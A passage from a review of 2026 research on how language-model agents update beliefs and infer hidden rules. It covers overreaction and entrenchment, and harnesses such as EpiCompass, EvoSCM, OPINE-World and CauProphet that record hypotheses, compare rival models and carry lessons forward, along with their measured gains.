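The way an agent's record presents the evidence can therefore affect how readily the agent revises the same conclusion. If a harness replaces 64 readings with a summary, the agent's current estimate may stay the same while its response to the next reading changes. Li and colleagues found that this difference nearly disappeared when the model first wrote out the counts. It then gave the 64 tosses about as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, in either form. The models also relied on the written counts when those were wrong, so writing them out helps only if the models count correctly.

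### Entrenchment and overreaction

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (both from 2026), hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this type of cell". The models then saw up to 16 real results from related experiments. After each result, they stated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

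On average, the models raised the probability they gave a hypothesis after a supporting result and lowered it after a contrary one, but they changed it too much. For example, a model might go from 50 to 80 percent on hypotheses that turn out to be true only two thirds of the time. It would have multiplied the odds by four when it should have only doubled them. The models' probabilities also depended on the order of the results. They gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to summaries covering the whole genome, which were only indirectly relevant.

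Neither model's probabilities were clearly more accurate than answering 50 percent every time, although both models ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. This was partly because their probabilities were too low. Low starting probabilities aren't clearly a mistake, though, because the researchers made half the test hypotheses true, and true ones may be rarer in the original data. The finding that the models overreact doesn't depend on this, because it comes from comparing updates that began from similar probabilities.

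Agents that choose their own experiments overreact too. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* by Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, molecule or set of reaction conditions over ten rounds of experiments. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and the experiments it proposed.

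Their test relies on the fact that a rational learner should not expect its belief to rise or fall on average. Suppose a learner thinks a rule is 50 percent likely and is about to take a reading that is right 80 percent of the time. Its belief is equally likely to move to 80 or 20 percent, so the expected change is zero. If it expected to end up at 60 percent on average, it should already be at 60. If, over many cases, confident beliefs tend to fall and doubtful ones tend to rise, that is a sign of overreaction. If confident beliefs tend to rise further, the learner is entrenched.

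Measurement errors can look like overreaction. A belief that is measured as unusually high is partly high by mistake, so the next measurement will probably be lower even if the learner is perfectly rational. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true beliefs, a rational learner's beliefs will appear to move 20 percent of the way back to the average. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found that all five models overreacted. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later batches.

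*Martingale Score* (2025) had used the same test without the correction and found the opposite, that models became entrenched as they reasoned. Measurement error can't explain that result, because it would have made the models look less entrenched. But that study compared a model's belief at the beginning and end of its reasoning, often with no new data, while Akke and colleagues' models got new results in every round. A model may well become more entrenched when it reasons without new data and still overreact when new results arrive.

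However, agents don't always revise their beliefs when new observations contradict them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), researchers questioned agents in simulated environments before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. The agents were unsure at first, became confident in a false belief after acting, and changed their view only slightly when the result contradicted it. They seem to have believed that the action did what they expected. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a similar fault in agents that search for information, which stick to a poor plan despite new findings. To measure it, the researchers kept the task and the findings the same and varied only whether the model saw the previous search as its own.

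An agent can also keep acting in much the same way while its beliefs change widely. In Akke and colleagues' study, 92 percent of the models' reasoning traces included an intention to explore, but the models mostly proposed experiments close to earlier ones. Telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the agent use them only through a statistical program, it explored much more. Its results were not clearly better, so the narrow search may not have hurt its performance much on these problems.

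### Can an agent be both stable and open?

An agent can also give up a correct hypothesis too easily. In CausalGame, MiMo-V2-Flash abandoned a winning drone design after one disappointing batch. If agents are made more willing to revise false beliefs, they may also abandon true ones more often.

This trade-off exists when the amount of evidence is fixed. Suppose one reading in five is wrong and the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts "lit".

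| The agent drops the hypothesis if | Drops a true one | Drops a false one |
|---|---|---|
| one reading is dark | 20% | 80% |
| two readings out of two are dark | 4% | 64% |
| at least three out of four are dark | 3% | 82% |

Under the second policy, the agent rejects fewer true hypotheses than under the first but keeps more false ones. The third policy is better than the first in both respects because the agent collects more evidence before deciding.

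An agent that keeps track of its evidence can also be firmer about some hypotheses than others. With these readings, the same way of updating lowers the probability of a hypothesis that rests on a single reading from 80 to 50 percent after one contrary result, but lowers that of a hypothesis with a lead of four readings only from 99.6 to 98.5 percent. The models in the coin experiment could not reliably update this way, because the weight they gave to old evidence depended on its form.

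Existing models can be both too reluctant and too ready to revise their answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that models held on to answers they could see they had given, yet became underconfident when another model criticized them. In a control condition that displayed a wrong answer, the model changed it 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its ordinary answers, so simple copying does not explain the first effect. Training such a model to revise more readily in general might reduce the first fault but worsen the second.

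Few studies are designed to detect both when agents keep false hypotheses and when they abandon true ones. *Failing to Falsify* counted a game as a success if any guess was right, so a model that found the rule in round 10 and abandoned it in round 11 got full credit. Recording an agent's confidence is also not enough to show whether it was right to keep a hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), whose agent writes down a probability for each hypothesis, offers two explanations for confident hypotheses that survive testing: the agent may have had good reason for its confidence, or its tests may have been too weak. A researcher who knows the truth could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent true and false hypotheses with equal support. The researcher would then present equally strong evidence against each, let the agent run more tests, and count how many true and false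 hypotheses it keeps.

Such a count would also have to allow for guesses that change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Failing to Falsify* took 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B and had the model guess again ten times from the same record. The new guess matched the original only 82 percent of the time.

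## What makes agents better at inferring hidden rules?

Several harnesses make agents write down each guess with the evidence for it, which should make the agents less likely to change a guess for no reason. Others make agents compare rival explanations, consider new kinds of rule, or reuse lessons from earlier tasks. The largest gains came from harnesses that express hypotheses as equations or programs and check their predictions against the evidence.

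### Writing down hypotheses and evidence

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses to record each hypothesis and its probability. To change a probability, the agent must attach evidence, and it must first certify that any computed result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It shelves hypotheses it can't test further.

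A 2026 agent built on GPT-5.5 used the protocol to study which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favors, and why. In one run, it proposed an explanation based on the atoms' electrons and gave it a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after tests. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. The agent then turned to a set of exceptions that became part of its final rule.

A planning agent with the same model and computation tools spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison used three runs per agent and measured which steps the agents took, not whether the rules they inferred were correct. The planning agent also had no tool for recording beliefs, so it may have updated them without recording the change. Because the model chooses each new probability, the protocol can't prevent it from changing a probability too much after a result.

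In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar harness, EpiCompass, on problems with known answers. After every experiment, EpiCompass reruns all the agent's hypotheses on all the results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then divides its confidence among the hypotheses. When it needs a new hypothesis, it writes four candidates and picks one. Before giving its final answer, it reviews the whole record, much like the verification step in CausaLab, and may run more experiments.

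The table shows the percentage of problems that agents solved with a simple harness and with EpiCompass.

| | Altered physical laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 → 60.9 | 64.2 → 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 → 53.0 | 87.7 → 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 → 72.1 | 69.1 → 85.2 |

For Flash-Lite on the physical laws, the share of runs in which it kept a belief despite recognizing contrary evidence fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent, and unsupported claims fell from 25.1 to 19.8 percent. The share of runs with too narrow a search hardly changed (16.9 against 14.8 percent).

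Yu and colleagues then removed the parts of EpiCompass one after another. On the physical laws, writing several candidates accounted for about half of the 13-point gain. On the enzyme reactions, updating beliefs accounted for 11 of the 15 points, and writing several candidates contributed nothing. EpiCompass also didn't always improve explanations. In the DiscoverPhysics worlds, it cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth, but the model's explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

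*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) isolated the effect of written notes. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes a program that predicts how an ARC-AGI-3 game behaves and keeps notes in plain English. In one note, the agent corrected its belief that a gate stays open once the player steps on a plate, because a second step had closed it. The agent also explained that earlier levels had fit both the old rule and the new one because it had never stepped on the plate twice in the relevant way.

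The researchers removed the notes and code comments but kept the program and the observations. In one game, the agent needed an average of 217 moves to clear the third level in five runs with notes, and 438 in five runs without them. Two of the runs without notes took 626 and 756 moves, which accounts for most of the difference. The other three took 249 to 289, not far above the 169 to 277 with notes. Notes may therefore help mainly by preventing occasional very long runs.

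Notes also seem to help the agent interpret evidence it already has. Given the same record of moves, agents with notes wrote programs that predicted 84 percent of new moves correctly on average, compared with 67 percent for agents without notes. But accuracy varied widely between runs.

### Keeping several rival models

An agent can write down several hypotheses and still pursue only one. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent maintain several structural causal models at once, six in the main version. In each round, the agent looks for an experiment for which the models predict different results and records each prediction. It then runs the experiment, revises the models whose predictions were wrong, and checks the revised models against all the earlier results.

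One round took place in a simulated world where particles attract each other with a force that fades quickly with distance. The agent's two remaining models agreed about distant particles, but at short range one had the force level off and the other had it keep growing. At a distance of 0.01, their predicted accelerations differed by a factor of 2.39, so the agent ran its experiment there. The result was 4.1 standard deviations from the first model's prediction and 12.0 from the second's.

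The agent kept the idea that the force levels off and revised the equations to include it. It replaced the distance r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant, and left the rest of the model unchanged. If ε were 0.1, a distance of 0.01 would become about 0.10, while a distance of 1 would become only 1.005. The revision therefore changed the predictions for close particles without making those for distant ones worse.

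A miss of 4.1 standard deviations is still large. The experiment showed which model was better but did not establish that this model was correct, so checking it against all the evidence matters.

Rival hypotheses also help when early evidence favors the wrong one. In a simulated gene network, the first four observations favored a model in which gene B activates gene C over one in which B suppresses C. The agent then chose conditions where the two models disagreed most. In one of these, the output was 115, while the activation model had predicted 25 and the suppression model 78. After 16 observations, the agent switched to the suppression model, which was correct. However, the task had supplied both types of network as candidates, so the agent only had to choose between them.

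Zhao and colleagues compared agents with and without EvoSCM in the DiscoverPhysics worlds. The table shows the scores for their explanations.

| | Simple harness | With EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 39.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 51.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 63.6% | 79.1% |

They also changed one part of the method at a time, using GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score |
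|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1% |
| No check against earlier evidence | 67.1% |
| No predictions before the experiment | 63.5% |
| One model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Random experiments | 47.5% |

Four models did about as well as six (74.9 percent), so a few rivals seem to be enough. Rival models didn't help when the agent chose its experiments at random or wrote its hypotheses as ordinary text. In both cases, it scored below the simple harness. Notes did help in OPINE-World, but there the agent had a working program either way. Ordinary text can record a doubt or a half-formed idea, but equations and programs make predictions that an experiment can clearly contradict.

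All these worlds are simulations. In the gene network, the final model's error was practically zero, which would not happen with real measurements.

### Widening the set of rules

Comparing rival hypotheses doesn't help if none of them is the right kind of rule. Alderete and colleagues studied this problem with the blicket machine whose rule changes partway through. In a harder version, the machine needed two of the five objects to activate before the switch and the other three after it.

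One harness took Claude Sonnet 4.5 through four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. A second version added monitoring by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the recent record and rated from 0 to 10 how strong the evidence was that, for example, a reliable rule had stopped working. At a rating of 6 or more, the harness added a message to the agent that the rule seemed to have changed, and a stage for investigating the change.

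| 50 runs each | No special harness | Stages | Stages and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered after the switch without seeing its effect | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct, among runs that saw the new rule at work | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The stages made the agent better at working out the new rule. Without them, every wrong answer from an agent that had seen the new rule at work named all five objects, which would light the machine even though two were irrelevant. The stages alone didn't raise the overall score, because the agent's more thorough testing triggered the switch more often, and it then often answered too soon. The monitors kept it experimenting instead of answering early.

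Alderete and colleagues wrote the extra possibilities into the monitors in advance: the rule might change, the order of the objects might matter, or the machine might be unreliable. So the agent never had to think of a new kind of rule itself. GX-Chen and colleagues' long lists of hypotheses have a similar limit.

OPINE-World can detect that the agent's description of a situation is incomplete without identifying what is missing. It counts the outcomes of each action on each type of object in each situation. Suppose the agent has pushed a certain kind of door ten times in what it describes as the same situation, and the door opened only five times. In a world without chance, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the description must be leaving something out. The harness then looks for a property that separates the pushes that opened the door from those that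 didn't, such as the position of a switch.

The harness uses entropy to rank these gaps. It adds one to each effect's count so that a small sample doesn't look conclusive. With two possible effects, five observations of each give the maximum entropy of 1, while ten of one and none of the other give 0.41. The harness then multiplies the entropy by the number of observations to give priority to mixed results that have come up often.

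Without this component, the agent's score on the public games fell from 78.4 to 58.2 percent, and it completed 12 games instead of 20. In two of the games it failed, it kept repeating similar moves and did not test the unexplained objects.

Noise would undermine this method. If one reading in five were wrong, nearly every record would be mixed, and the harness would search for hidden properties to explain the errors. Alderete and colleagues tested a noisy machine, on which the right objects worked only 70 percent of the time. Their monitor for unreliability flagged the machine in 77 percent of the runs. Even so, the agent was right in 73 percent of the runs, compared with 77 percent without a special harness. Knowing that the evidence is noisy doesn't help unless the agent also repeats tests and weighs the results. For a fixed list of examples that contains errors, inferring rules from random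 subsets is a more direct remedy.

### Carrying lessons forward

The agents described so far mostly start each task from scratch. In Wu and Lu's harness, CauProphet, the agent keeps what it learns about causes and reuses it in later tasks. It stores each causal relationship with the conditions and time scale for which it held. For a new task, it looks up relevant relationships and judges whether their conditions apply.

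Each lesson has a score L, which starts at 0.25 if the agent has no earlier hypothesis. L rises by 0.5, 1 or 2 for each task that supports the lesson, depending on the agent's confidence, and falls by the same amounts for each task that contradicts it. The estimated probability that the lesson is true is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Wu and Lu tested the harness, CauProphet, by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, search for formulas that predict which stocks will do best the next day. The model submitted one formula for each of 12 half-year periods and saw the results before submitting the next. CauProphet had the best average score at 5.15, where 100 would be a perfect match between the predicted and actual rankings. An agent without memory scored 4.46, and one that kept ordinary text notes scored 4.11.

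CauProphet's entire lead over the agent with text notes comes from the second half of 2016, when CauProphet scored 8.25 and the agent with notes scored −5.06. Over the other 11 periods, the agent with notes did slightly better on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that storing causes is better than storing text.

A second experiment shows more clearly how a remembered lesson can do harm. The two kinds of agent searched the same historical data in five rounds. The agent with text notes tried 18 formulas in the first round but only two in the last, and it submitted the same formula every time. CauProphet kept trying 18 formulas a round, and its score on later data rose from 4.21 to 4.82, while the score of the agent with text notes stayed at 4.19.

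CauProphet could also retain a false conclusion. Suppose an agent uses a probe that warms the liquid it measures, and in five separate tasks the agent concludes with high confidence that the liquid produces heat. The score rises to 0.25 + 5 × 2 = 10.25, for a probability of 99.996 percent. One high-confidence finding to the contrary lowers the probability only to 99.97 percent, and the agent would need six to bring the score below zero. The formula treats the tasks as independent evidence, but the same faulty probe produced all five results.

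The stored conditions could further protect the lesson. If the agent later uses a better probe and records its finding under different conditions, CauProphet stores the finding as a separate lesson and leaves the old score unchanged. That is sensible when the conditions matter, but it also lets the agent dismiss a contradiction by attributing it to different conditions. A true lesson can also be lost, because the harness stops following a stored relationship once its score reaches zero, and the agent may never test it again.

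Yu and colleagues describe another harness, PoS, that has agents state their beliefs during long tasks and checks those beliefs for consistency. Such a check wouldn't catch the false lesson about the liquid, which is consistent with every reading. They also describe methods that choose experiments by how much the results might change the agent's beliefs. These could help if the agent considers that its probe may be at fault.

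### Trying to refute a finding

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents should run experiments designed to overturn their findings, but does not test whether this works. In the number game, prompts against confirmation bias helped models that reasoned before answering, which offers some support for the idea.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing EpiCompass with Popper, which tries to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent submits it. Popper designs and runs experiments to test it and tells the agent whether the hypothesis passed each one. On the altered physical laws, these tests raised Flash-Lite's score from 46.6 to 53.7 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 37.7 to 44.2, but did not change Muse-Glimmer-30B's score of 66.5.

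On the enzyme reactions, Popper raised Flash-Lite's score from 64.2 to 75.3 percent but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 87.7 to 70.4. One possible reason is that a badly designed test can reject a correct hypothesis, which does more harm to an agent that is usually right. If so, telling the agent how strong each test was, as well as whether the hypothesis passed, would help.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

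Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5 percent of the explained variation in their agents' success to the harness. But OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 1.5 to 78.4 percent, and OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Both can be true, because Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two similar harnesses. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of harnesses matters. Besides EvoSCM, they tested ReasoningBank, which turns an agent's earlier reasoning into reusable notes.

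| Explanation score | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 39.8% | 51.6% |
| With ReasoningBank | 36.6% | 51.3% |
| With EvoSCM | 65.3% | 75.1% |

If a study compared only the first two rows, the harness would account for about 2 percent of the variation among the four scores and the model for 97 percent. If it instead compared the first and last rows, with the same models and task, the harness would account for 84 percent and the model for 16 percent.

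The tasks also differ in length. An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, which gives the agent more to forget than a short task does, so a harness that keeps the model's earlier work can make a huge difference. So can a harness like Schema or OPINE-World, which also lets the agent plan with a program. The 77-point gain for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects several changes at once, and notes or lists of hypotheses may account for only part of it.

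The models in Ríos-García and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and weaker models may benefit less from an elaborate harness. With the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them, while GPT-4.1, from 2025, proposed an average of 4.0. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

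EvoSCM closed between 42 and 48 percent of the gap to a perfect score for each of the three models. Its gain shrank from 25.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 15.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the better models also had less room to improve, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean they need less help.

Zhao and colleagues also gave one language model the causal models that another had built. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small 2026 model, scored 30.7 percent with the simple harness and 48.9 percent with causal models it had built using EvoSCM. It scored 74.0 percent with causal models built by GPT-5.6 Sol, close to Sol's own 79.1 percent. The small model could use a good causal model but had trouble building one, even with the same harness as Sol.

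### Training the model itself

None of these harnesses changes the language model's weights. There is less evidence about training models to infer hidden rules. The clearest example is the fine-tuning in *Failing to Falsify*, whose effect carried over from the number game to a blicket test. Yu and colleagues also mention Agent-BRACE, which trains a separate model to state an agent's beliefs and how certain it is of them.

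General progress in training has also helped. With the simple harness, GPT-5.6 Sol explained the DiscoverPhysics worlds about as well as GPT-5.4 did with EvoSCM (63.6 against 65.3 percent). Four months of model development therefore improved results about as much as EvoSCM did. Successive models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training made the difference.
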